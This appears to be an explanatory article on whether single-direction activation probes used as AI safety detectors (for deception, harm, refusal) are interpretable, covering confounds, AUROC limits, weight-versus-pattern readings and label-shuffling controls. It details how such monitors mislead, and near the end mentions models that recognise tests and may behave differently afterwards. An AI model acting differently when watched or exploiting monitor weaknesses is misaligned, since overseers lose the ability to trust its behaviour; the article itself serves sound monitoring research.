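# Does a single activation direction make an AI safety detector interpretable?

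## What a single-direction detector is and what is claimed for it

A language model computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it produces. Some safety detectors use these numbers instead of the finished text. The simplest kind takes one list of them, measures how far it lies along a single fixed direction, and flags the text when the measurement is high. Developers name the direction after a concept such as "deception" or "harm", so the detector appears to measure that concept inside the model.

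Single-direction detectors are appealing partly because they add almost no computation. The model has to compute the activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Another reason is that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the computation behind its answer, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Researchers also often call these detectors interpretable, in contrast to classifiers whose workings nobody can follow. "Interpretable" covers several claims, some much easier to support than others, and distinguishing them requires a few terms.

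### Activations and layers

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds new values to the list, computed partly from the lists of earlier tokens, and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is one token's list at one layer.

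*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) mainly tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 2,800 activations, or about ten million numbers. Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, 3,584 numbers fix a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, also described by a list of 3,584 numbers.

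### From labelled examples to a direction

The usual way to find a direction is to collect examples with and without the property of interest. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio build pairs of conversations from 306 true facts, following a design by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The opening instruction describes the model as an honest AI assistant in one conversation of each pair and as a deceptive one in the other. A user then asks for a fact, and both conversations end with the same unfinished reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which stops before it becomes true or false. Each conversation has 56 tokens, but the probe uses only the seven in the reply, because the instruction contains the label the probe is meant to predict.

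A probe is a small classifier trained on activations like these. The plainest recipe for a linear one is the difference of means:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Here w is the direction, the positive examples are the activations from the deceptive versions, and the negative examples are those from the honest ones. The score of a new activation h is its dot product with w, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

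score = w·h

Suppose each activation has three numbers. The positive activations are (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), with mean (4, 1, 1), and the negative ones are (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), with mean (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives w = (3, −1, 0). A new activation h = (3, 2, 5) scores 3×3 + (−1)×2 + 0×5 = 7. The positive examples score 8 and 14 and the negative ones 2 and 0, so the new activation's score is closer to those of the positive examples. Its third number, 5, is the largest of the three but doesn't affect the score, because the two class means are equal in that position.

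*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this recipe mass-mean probing and compares it with logistic regression, the other common choice. Logistic regression turns w·h + b, where b is a constant, into a probability between 0 and 1, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a version of logistic regression trained on a single layer as the baseline approach to monitoring activations.

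Difference of means and logistic regression can return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark imagine a model in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, lies along another that is not at right angles to it. If true and false statements cover the same topics, topic cancels out of the difference of means, leaving the truth direction. Logistic regression is fitted to keep individual examples on the correct sides of a boundary, so it tilts its direction to offset the scatter that topic causes. The tilted direction may well sort the examples better, but it no longer lines up with the truth direction.

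Neither calculation contains anything about deception. The direction's name and the meaning of a high score both come from the labels. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of detectors for rule-following, the positive examples are the texts that keep the rules, so a high score indicates compliance rather than a violation. Labels with the same name can also record different things. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, label arguments "valid" or "invalid" by the model's own verdicts, right or wrong, because they want a direction for what the model treats as valid. Someone who labelled the same arguments by the rules of logic would get a different w and might give it the same name.

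### From a score to a flag

Each token in a passage has its own activation and therefore its own score, so the detector has to pool the scores into one number. It can use the last token's score, the average, or the maximum, and the choice can change the result. Suppose five tokens score 1, 1, 11, 1 and 1, and the detector flags any passage that scores above 6. It flags this passage if it uses the maximum, which is 11, but not if it uses the average, which is 3, or the last score, which is 1. Averaging works less well on longer texts, because one harmful sentence hardly changes the mean. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, because a single stray token can push the passage over the threshold.

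*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists these rules along with some compromises, such as averaging over a short moving window and taking the highest average. It also includes attention pooling, which learns a second vector to decide how much each token counts. A detector with attention pooling is not strictly a single-direction detector, because its score depends on two learned vectors and the weight on each token changes with the text.

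A careful developer also chooses the layer and the threshold, using data that was not used to fit the direction. The compliance audit uses 40 per cent of its pairs to fit the direction, 20 per cent to pick the layer, 20 per cent to set the threshold, and the last 20 per cent only once, for the final test.

Two numbers describe how well the detector works. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the detector wrongly flags at a given threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In the three-number example, both positives score above both negatives, so the AUROC is 1.0. If a third negative scores 10, which is above one of the two positives, five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order and the AUROC falls to 0.83.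 A threshold of 6 then wrongly flags one of the three negatives, for a false positive rate of one in three.

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks examples, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsifying runs, and at 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent. Even at the stricter setting, a service that handles a million harmless turns a day would see ten thousand false alarms, so a practical detector has to work at very low false positive rates.

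### Why look for a concept along one direction

It is not obvious that something as loose as deception should correspond to an arrow. The reason for expecting it is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put in roughly its current form: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. An activation is then a sum,

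h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as if a fixed step led from male to female.

Elhage and colleagues also argue from the mechanics of a network, which mostly multiplies and adds. If a feature lies along a direction, the next layer can pick it out in one step with a dot product, the same operation the detector performs. A feature stored in a more complicated way would take the network several steps to recover. A linear detector therefore tests for features in the form the model can most easily use, which makes a single direction a sensible place to start.

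How strongly the linear representation hypothesis supports a single-direction detector depends on which version of the hypothesis one holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version avoids these counterexamples but does not imply that any particular feature is linear. Researchers have reported linear directions for truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy, deception and harmful behaviour, but Lee and colleagues stress that a result for one feature or model does not carry over to another. The hypothesis therefore gives a developer good reason to search for a deception direction, but it does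 not show that the direction found represents deception.

Elhage and colleagues add a complication they call superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 3,584 dimensions has room for only 3,584 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly so. A network can use these extra directions to store features, provided that few features are active at once. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. A score along any one direction can therefore mix several concepts. Superposition would also explain why so many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. A direction can be polysemantic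 in the same way.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the packing. It is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies the method to language models. Training needs no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

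### Reading along a direction and pushing along it

Everything up to this point leaves the model alone. An intervention changes an activation along a direction while the model is running, to see whether the output changes as predicted. Adding the direction is steering:

h becomes h + a·w

where a sets the strength. Removing it is ablation:

h becomes h − ((w·h)/(w·w))·w

In the three-number example, w·h is 7 and w·w is 10, so ablation turns (3, 2, 5) into (0.9, 2.7, 5), which has a score of zero. Steering with a = 1 turns the average negative activation, (1, 2, 1), into the average positive one, (4, 1, 1). Bajwa and Poesio calibrate all their steering this way, so one unit of strength always moves an activation by the difference between the two class averages.

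A direction that works for reading a concept from a model's activations may not work for steering the model. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show why in theory in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. An equivalent model could store the first number of every activation at ten times the size, with all later weights adjusted to compensate. In that model, a step from "honest" to "deceptive" needs a first entry ten times as large, while a probe needs a first entry one-tenth as large to give the same scores as before. The step and the probe therefore change differently, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims, some about what one can read from an activation and others about what happens when one changes it.

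### Four claims in one word

Researchers use "interpretable" freely. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) calls standard linear probes "highly interpretable", but the contrast is with more elaborate probes, so the remark is mostly about how simple the arithmetic is. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) fits a linear probe to each of 55 kinds of harmful content, among them racial hate and employment scams, and presents the result as "55 interpretable directions". Those directions have names, so a reader will take "interpretable" to mean that the names are accurate. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a linear probe on the grounds that a nonlinear one could succeed without matching any interpretable direction in the model. A developer who shows a single-direction detector to an auditor may want "interpretable" to mean even more.

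The weakest claim is that the calculation is transparent. A developer can support it by publishing the direction, layer, pooling rule and threshold, so that anyone with access to the activations can reproduce the score and see how it was calculated. This requires no experiments on the model's behaviour. Any single linear direction meets this standard, even one derived from random labels.

The detector's formula does not establish that the direction is named correctly, and neither does a high AUROC. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose T is 1 when the target property is present and 0 when it is absent, and N is 1 or 0 in the same way for another property that tends to accompany it. One detector's score is T, and the other's is T + 0.5N. On the second detector, every text with the target scores at least 1 and every text without it scores at most 0.5. Both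 detectors therefore have an AUROC of 1.0, but only the second detector's score changes when N changes and T stays fixed.

N is a confound, a property that correlates with the label in the data but isn't the property the detector is named after. In the Pluto pairs, the model that reads "You are a deceptive AI assistant" may be representing an intention to deceive, but it may instead be representing a role it has been given to play or simply an unusual instruction. Marks and Tegmark raise the same worry about earlier truth probes, which failed on sentences containing "not" and may have found something that only correlates with truth. To distinguish the target from its confounds, the detector should be tested on texts in which the confound varies while the target stays fixed, prompts in a different format or wording, and harmless texts that resemble the harmful ones. The claim also needs some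 check on whether several concepts share the direction. Klein would require anyone who makes the claim to list the plausible confounds and report a test for each. Passing all these tests is necessary but not sufficient, since nobody can list every confound.

Even if a direction is named correctly, the model may not use it. An activation can contain information that no later layer uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that "decodability does not imply that the model relies on these features". Showing that the model uses a direction requires an intervention. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing the activations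 changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that the intervention works under the conditions tested. Even that does not establish that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes to the same behaviour could exist.

A push on the activations also has to have more effect than a fair baseline, since a strong enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) match pushes by their side effects, setting the strength of each so that it disturbs the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Their baseline is a push in a random direction, set the same way.

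Whether a model uses a direction is a separate question from whether the direction is labelled correctly. A model could rely heavily on a direction that represents role-play but that a developer has labelled deception. Steering along it would change the output, perhaps even towards lying, but the label would still be wrong. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts accurate detection together with effective control as evidence that a direction is how the model represents a concept. This is reasonable, but a direction that represents a confound can pass both tests. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out a stricter standard, due to Harding, which also requires that the representation can be wrong. When the model errs because the direction holds the wrong value, moving the activation towards the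 true value should correct the error.

An auditor usually cares most about the claim that the score explains why the model produced a particular output. The detector's formula makes the score the reason for the flag, but the score may have nothing to do with why the model wrote that output. Average results can't show this for a single output, because if ablating a direction changed the output on 60 of 100 prompts, the flagged prompt could still be one of the other 40.

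Joshi and colleagues class this as a counterfactual question, namely whether the output for this particular input would have been different if the activation had been different. They regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An auditor can at least rerun the flagged prompt with the direction ablated and compare the original reply's probability with and without the ablation, since a single new sample may differ by chance. If the reply becomes much less likely, and ablating a random direction with equal side effects does not change its probability, then the direction mattered on that occasion. To say that the model replied as it did because of deception, the auditor also needs "deception" to be the correct label for the direction.

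## What the calculation behind a score shows

Anyone with the activations and the direction can recompute a detector's score, but whether they learn anything from this depends on what the numbers represent.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) challenges the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Lipton distinguishes several meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance if they can prove that it reaches a single solution. Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency, but they are decomposable only if their inputs have intuitive meanings, which rules out models with what Lipton calls "anonymous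 features".

Named inputs make a score easier to understand. The American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The inputs include the debt ratio and the number of late payments, so a loan applicant can understand what a weight on late payments means. Named inputs can also expose mistakes. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Since the input is named, a reader can notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk and look for the reason.

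A single-direction detector for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 3,584 unnamed inputs. An auditor can't interpret a weight of 0.03 on the 1,207th input, because nobody knows what that input represents, and if the model stores its features in superposition, it may not represent any one thing. A confound as glaring as the asthma one could go unnoticed in these weights. The detector also isn't simulatable in practice, because a person taking ten seconds per multiplication would need about ten hours to score one token.

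The dot product is also only the last step. The language model first computes the activation through layers that nobody can follow. An ordinary neural-network classifier too has many opaque layers, usually followed by a dot product with a list of weights. If a final dot product made a detector interpretable, it would make nearly every neural classifier interpretable.

Still, the simplicity of the calculation is useful when the direction is a difference of means, because a few lines of algebra then show exactly how the training data shape it.

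### How imbalances in the data enter the direction

Suppose that an activation is a sum of feature directions W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on, each multiplied by the feature's strength, as the linear representation hypothesis has it. Only the strengths vary from text to text, so averaging the activations of the positive examples only averages the strengths. The same goes for the negative examples, and subtracting one mean from the other gives

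w = Δ₁W₁ + Δ₂W₂ + Δ₃W₃ + …

where each Δ is a feature's average strength in the positive examples minus its average strength in the negative ones. A feature with the same average in both classes has a Δ of zero and drops out. Every other feature enters the direction in proportion to its Δ, whether or not it has anything to do with the label. If the deceptive examples are longer than the honest ones and mention money more often, then length and money are both part of the "deception" direction.

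Many small imbalances can together contribute as much to w as the target feature does. Suppose the target feature has a Δ of 1, a hundred other features have a Δ of 0.1 each, and all the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Together the hundred features contribute a vector of length √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, the same length as the target's contribution. The cosine between w and the target direction, which would be 1 if they lined up and 0 if they were at right angles, falls to 0.71. Even a careful developer can get imbalances this large by chance. If each of the hundred features has strength 1 in half of all texts and 0 in the rest, and the developer collects 50 examples per class, each feature's average typically differs between the classes by about 0.1.

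A perfectly balanced feature drops out of w but can still affect the score. Unless its direction is at right angles to w, texts that contain it will score a little higher or lower than texts that don't.

A small example shows how badly one large imbalance in the training data can mislead. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. Deception adds 1 to the first, and role-play adds 2 to the second. In the training data, 90 per cent of the deceptive texts and 20 per cent of the honest ones are role-play. The mean activation is then (1, 1.8) for deceptive texts and (0, 0.4) for honest ones, so w, their difference, is (1, 1.4). The average scores of the two classes are 3.52 and 0.56, and a threshold halfway between them is 2.04.

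| Text | Activation | Share of its class in training | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive role-play | (1, 2) | 90% | 3.8 | correct flag |
| Plain deception | (1, 0) | 10% | 1.0 | missed |
| Honest role-play | (0, 2) | 20% | 2.8 | false alarm |
| Plain honest text | (0, 0) | 80% | 0 | correctly ignored |

The detector flags honest role-play and misses plain deception. Its direction has a cosine of 0.81 with role-play and only 0.58 with deception, so "role-play" would be a better name for it. Its AUROC on the training data is still 0.98. Deceptive role-play, which makes up 90 per cent of the deceptive texts, scores higher than every honest text. Plain deception, the other 10 per cent, scores higher than only the plain honest texts, which are 80 per cent of the honest ones. The AUROC is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8. The missing 0.02 comes from pairs of plain deception and honest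 role-play, which would show what the detector responds to but make up only 2 per cent of the pairs in the training data.

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to catch plain deception also flags all honest role-play. The AUROC also depends heavily on the mix of texts. It would be 0.75 if role-play made up half of each class. If the imbalance were reversed, with role-play making up 10 per cent of deceptive texts and 80 per cent of honest ones, it would be 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

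The fault is easy to spot in this example because the two numbers have names. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the detector's weights to (1.70, 0.28) but leaves every score the same. The two new numbers have no names, so an auditor who saw only these weights could not tell that most of the direction came from role-play. In a real model, the mixture is spread over thousands of numbers.

### When another fitting method helps

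A developer could avoid this particular error without collecting new data, for example by whitening the activations before comparing the class means. Whitening rescales the activations so that directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot count for less. In the role-play example, role-play varies a lot within each class, while deception doesn't vary. If we add random noise with a variance of 0.01 on each axis, the average variance within a class is 0.01 on the deception axis and 0.51 on the role-play axis. Whitening divides each entry of w by the matching variance, which gives (100, 2.7), or (1, 0.027) after rescaling. Plain deception now scores 1.0 and honest role-play about 0.05, with a threshold near 0.53, so the detector classifies both correctly.

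Logistic regression can find the same solution. The first number alone separates the noise-free classes perfectly, and with enough training and no penalty on large weights, the direction approaches (1, 0).

Both methods work here only because the training data include some plain deception and some honest role-play. If every deceptive text were role-play and no honest text were, the activations would all be (1, 2) or (0, 0), apart from noise. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both rank these examples perfectly, so we couldn't tell from the data which one represents deception. The difference of means would give (1, 2), and whitening and logistic regression would do no better. The resulting detector would have an AUROC of 1.0 on these examples, higher than the flawed detector's 0.98, but it would still flag honest role-play and miss plain deception.

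Only different data can help in this situation. According to Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, for a difference of means to find the direction along which activations change with a concept, the change has to follow a fixed direction and the developer has to control the other factors. Their experiment used an image model and photographs in which water birds appeared only over water and land birds only over land. To get a direction for the background alone, they put each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background and subtracted one background's average activations from the other's, which cancelled out the birds. The equivalent for deception would be pairs of texts that differ only in deception, which are much harder to make than pictures of the same bird on two backgrounds.

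With real language models, a few counterexamples in the training data may not be enough. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In their training data, 95 per cent of the harmful requests had an adversarial style, such as role-play or a hypothetical, and 95 per cent of the harmless ones were direct. They tested the detectors on data where the link between style and harm was the same, absent or reversed. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for layer 10 of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The top row shows what a detector would get if it responded only to style.

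| Detector | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Difference of means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| Direction shared by both styles | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |

Both standard methods look excellent on test data that resemble the training data, but so would a detector of style alone. When the link between style and harm is reversed, both do worse than guessing. Their accuracy stays far above the 5 per cent that a detector of style alone would score, so they do respond partly to harm. Logistic regression is barely better than the difference of means. Its advantage was clearer at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 37.2 per cent on the reversed data against 22.7, though both are still worse than guessing.

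The last row shows the method Karlekar and colleagues propose, which fits one direction shared by both styles and a separate correction for each style. The accuracy in that row is for the shared direction alone. To use the method, a developer has to know the confound in advance and label every training example for it. Even with those labels, the result varies from model to model. At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction reached only 51.5 per cent on the reversed data.

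One possible reason why logistic regression keeps using a confound is that a probe can use other features even when the concept alone would classify every example correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Most of their assumptions make the probe's task easy. The activations are fixed and centred on zero, the concept and the other features occupy separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates separate the classes perfectly. Their proof concerns the probe with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches this solution on separable data if trained long enough.

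The remaining assumption is that the other features also separate the classes among the few hardest examples, those nearest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept. If they do, the widest-margin probe gives these features some weight.

In an example with four points, the first number represents the concept and the second represents some other feature. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first number classifies all four correctly, and the nearest points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are at a distance of 1 from that boundary. The direction (1, 1) also classifies all four correctly, and every point is 1.41 from its boundary. Training the probe to maximize the distance to the nearest points therefore produces the direction (1, 1), which gives the other feature as much weight as the concept. The probe then misclassifies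 a new positive example at (1, −2), which the concept alone would classify correctly.

The deception example doesn't have this problem because its hardest cases include plain deception and honest role-play, so role-play can't separate the deceptive cases from the honest ones. Real texts vary in how deceptive they are. If the slightly deceptive texts in a training set were all role-play and the honest texts most similar to them were all plain, logistic regression would rely on role-play too.

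Kumar and colleagues ran experiments without these assumptions, but mostly on removing concepts rather than detecting them. They took classifiers that did not use a certain concept, then repeatedly trained a probe for that concept and removed the probe's direction from the activations. If the probes had found only the concept, the classifiers would have stayed as accurate as before. On artificial data, their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Some of this drop must come from removing so many directions, since accuracy fell even when the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's task. But accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger, as one would expect if the probes had picked up features that the task needed.

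Kumar and colleagues also offer a spuriousness score that an auditor could adapt. It is the distance from 1 of a ratio: a classifier's accuracy on examples that go against the correlation, divided by a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. For a deception detector, these examples would be plain deception and honest role-play. The clean classifier could be a probe trained only on role-play texts, where the presence of role-play can't predict the label. The difference-of-means detector in the role-play example misclassifies all of these examples. If the clean probe classifies them all correctly, the detector's score is 1. A detector as accurate as the clean probe would score 0.

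### Large weights that carry no signal

Besides confounds, research in brain imaging gives another reason not to read meaning into a detector's weights. Researchers in that field had long trained linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and assumed that the sensors with the largest weights were the ones that mattered. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this assumption can be badly wrong.

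Suppose one sensor records s + n, where s is a brain signal and n is a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only n. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first to recover s, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor records none of the signal, but its weight is as large as the first's because its reading is needed to cancel the disturbance.

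A channel that carries no signal can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and the same mean on the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class. The best linear classifier raises this to 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. A channel that does carry the signal can also get a small weight. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

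Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter is the list of weights that extracts the signal, and a pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single filter w, the pattern is

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels, a table of how each pair of channels varies together. In both of the examples above, the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly puts the signal in the first channel alone. Filter and pattern have the same direction if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but channels in real brain recordings are almost never uncorrelated.

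Filters and patterns also differ widely in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 linear probes on activations from two models' step-by-step reasoning. Each probe predicted whether copying an activation into a run in which the model answers immediately would produce the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The weights also changed more than the patterns when the training questions changed. Among five versions of the same probe, the two least similar sets of weights had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that regression can also put large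 weights on directions in which activations barely vary.

The patterns that Mehrafarin and Konstas computed were almost identical to the differences of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. A close match is almost mathematically necessary, and the match is exact for a probe fitted by ordinary least squares. A difference of means is therefore already a pattern, and none of its entries serve to cancel noise. This makes it less accurate. In the example with correlated noise, it uses only the first channel and stays at a correlation of 0.83.

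A pattern also has a weakness, because it includes whatever accompanies the signal in the data. In the role-play example, the filter (1, 0) responds only to deception. When half the texts are deceptive, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix gives the pattern (0.25, 0.35), which has the same direction as (1, 1.4), the flawed difference of means. The pattern contains role-play because role-play and deception tend to occur together in those texts. An auditor who judged the detector by its pattern would conclude that it mostly measured role-play, even though honest role-play would never trigger it.

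## Checking whether the format and wording of the data explain the result

The algebra of the difference of means shows that imbalances in the training data enter the direction, but a developer has to find out which imbalances a particular dataset has. Many are differences in vocabulary, length, layout and phrasing. Developers often take positive and negative examples from different collections, such as harmful requests from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions, and these collections differ in many ways besides harm.

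A developer can check in four steps whether a detector relies on such differences:

1. Train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels, and compare it with the detector.
2. Train the detector on shuffled labels to see how it scores when there is nothing to learn.
3. Rewrite examples so that surface features no longer go with the label, and see which of the two the detector follows.
4. Retrain the detector on data in which surface features and label are uncorrelated.

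### Classifiers that see only the text

The usual text-only baseline is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in a prompt and ignores word order. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, notes that this is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations. Tsatsos also tries pairs of neighbouring words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. Trying several baselines matters because a weak one makes the probe look better than it is.

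*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) scores each probe by its margin over the strongest of four baselines that do not use activations. The probes use the activation just before a small model starts to answer a factual question. One predicts whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer, and it beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Another predicts whether the answer will be correct. On Qwen3-1.7B it beat the best baseline by only 2.4 points, which is within the variation between test splits. Even a probe with no signal would tend to show a small positive margin, because Kazei takes the probe's best result over 29 layers but the best of only four baselines.

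If the word-count baseline matches the probe's accuracy, that accuracy is no evidence that the probe's direction is labelled correctly. The probe may still be responding to more than words, since two classifiers can agree on data where alarming words and harm occur together, then disagree on data where they don't. If the probe is clearly more accurate than the baseline, word counts can't be the whole explanation. For example, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.83 for a text-only classifier that tells positive from negative sentiment and 0.97 for a detector that uses activations, probably because sentiment depends on how words combine. However, layout or phrasing could still explain the probe's higher accuracy.

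### Shuffled labels

The control with random labels comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn such tags by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about what ELMo's activations encode, because it learned random tags almost as well.

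*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design. In real language, a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag. The best possible model for the control therefore just memorises each word's tag.

A safety detector usually has one label per prompt, and a developer can shuffle these labels. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit even shuffled labels on a few hundred training prompts, but it should do no better than guessing on new prompts. If it does better, the procedure is flawed, for example because the best layer was chosen on the test data. For a difference of means built from pairs of prompts, Noël (2026) randomly flips which member of each pair counts as positive, then scores the resulting direction against the true labels (*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*). This gives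 the AUROC that a meaningless direction reaches when the layer is chosen by the same rules.

Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound, because it breaks their link with the confound as well as with the target. A detector that responds only to whether a prompt has lettered answer options could score 99 per cent on the real labels and 50 per cent on shuffled ones, and so pass the control.

A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give a random label to each source dataset instead of each prompt. A probe would probably do well on this control, because it could succeed just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear classifier on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to identify which of more than a dozen datasets a prompt came from. The classifier was right 89 per cent of the time.

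### Moving a format from one context to another

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave differently once the test is over. Researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages and have taken high accuracy as evidence of evaluation awareness. But benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, and users rarely write like that. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested whether such a probe responds to the context (test or ordinary use) or to the layout.

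The experiment pairs each context, evaluation or deployment, with each format, benchmark or casual. The usual training data covers two of these four combinations. Its evaluation prompts are questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and its deployment prompts are casual first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Devbunova made the deployment prompts in benchmark format by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The evaluation prompts in casual format are opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues.

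Length was also a confound, since the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. The rewriting had also added answers to some of the prompts. After Devbunova removed these answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classified as evaluation rose from 55 to 70 per cent to 94 to 95 per cent. The answers had hidden much of the effect, presumably because real benchmark questions stop before the answer.

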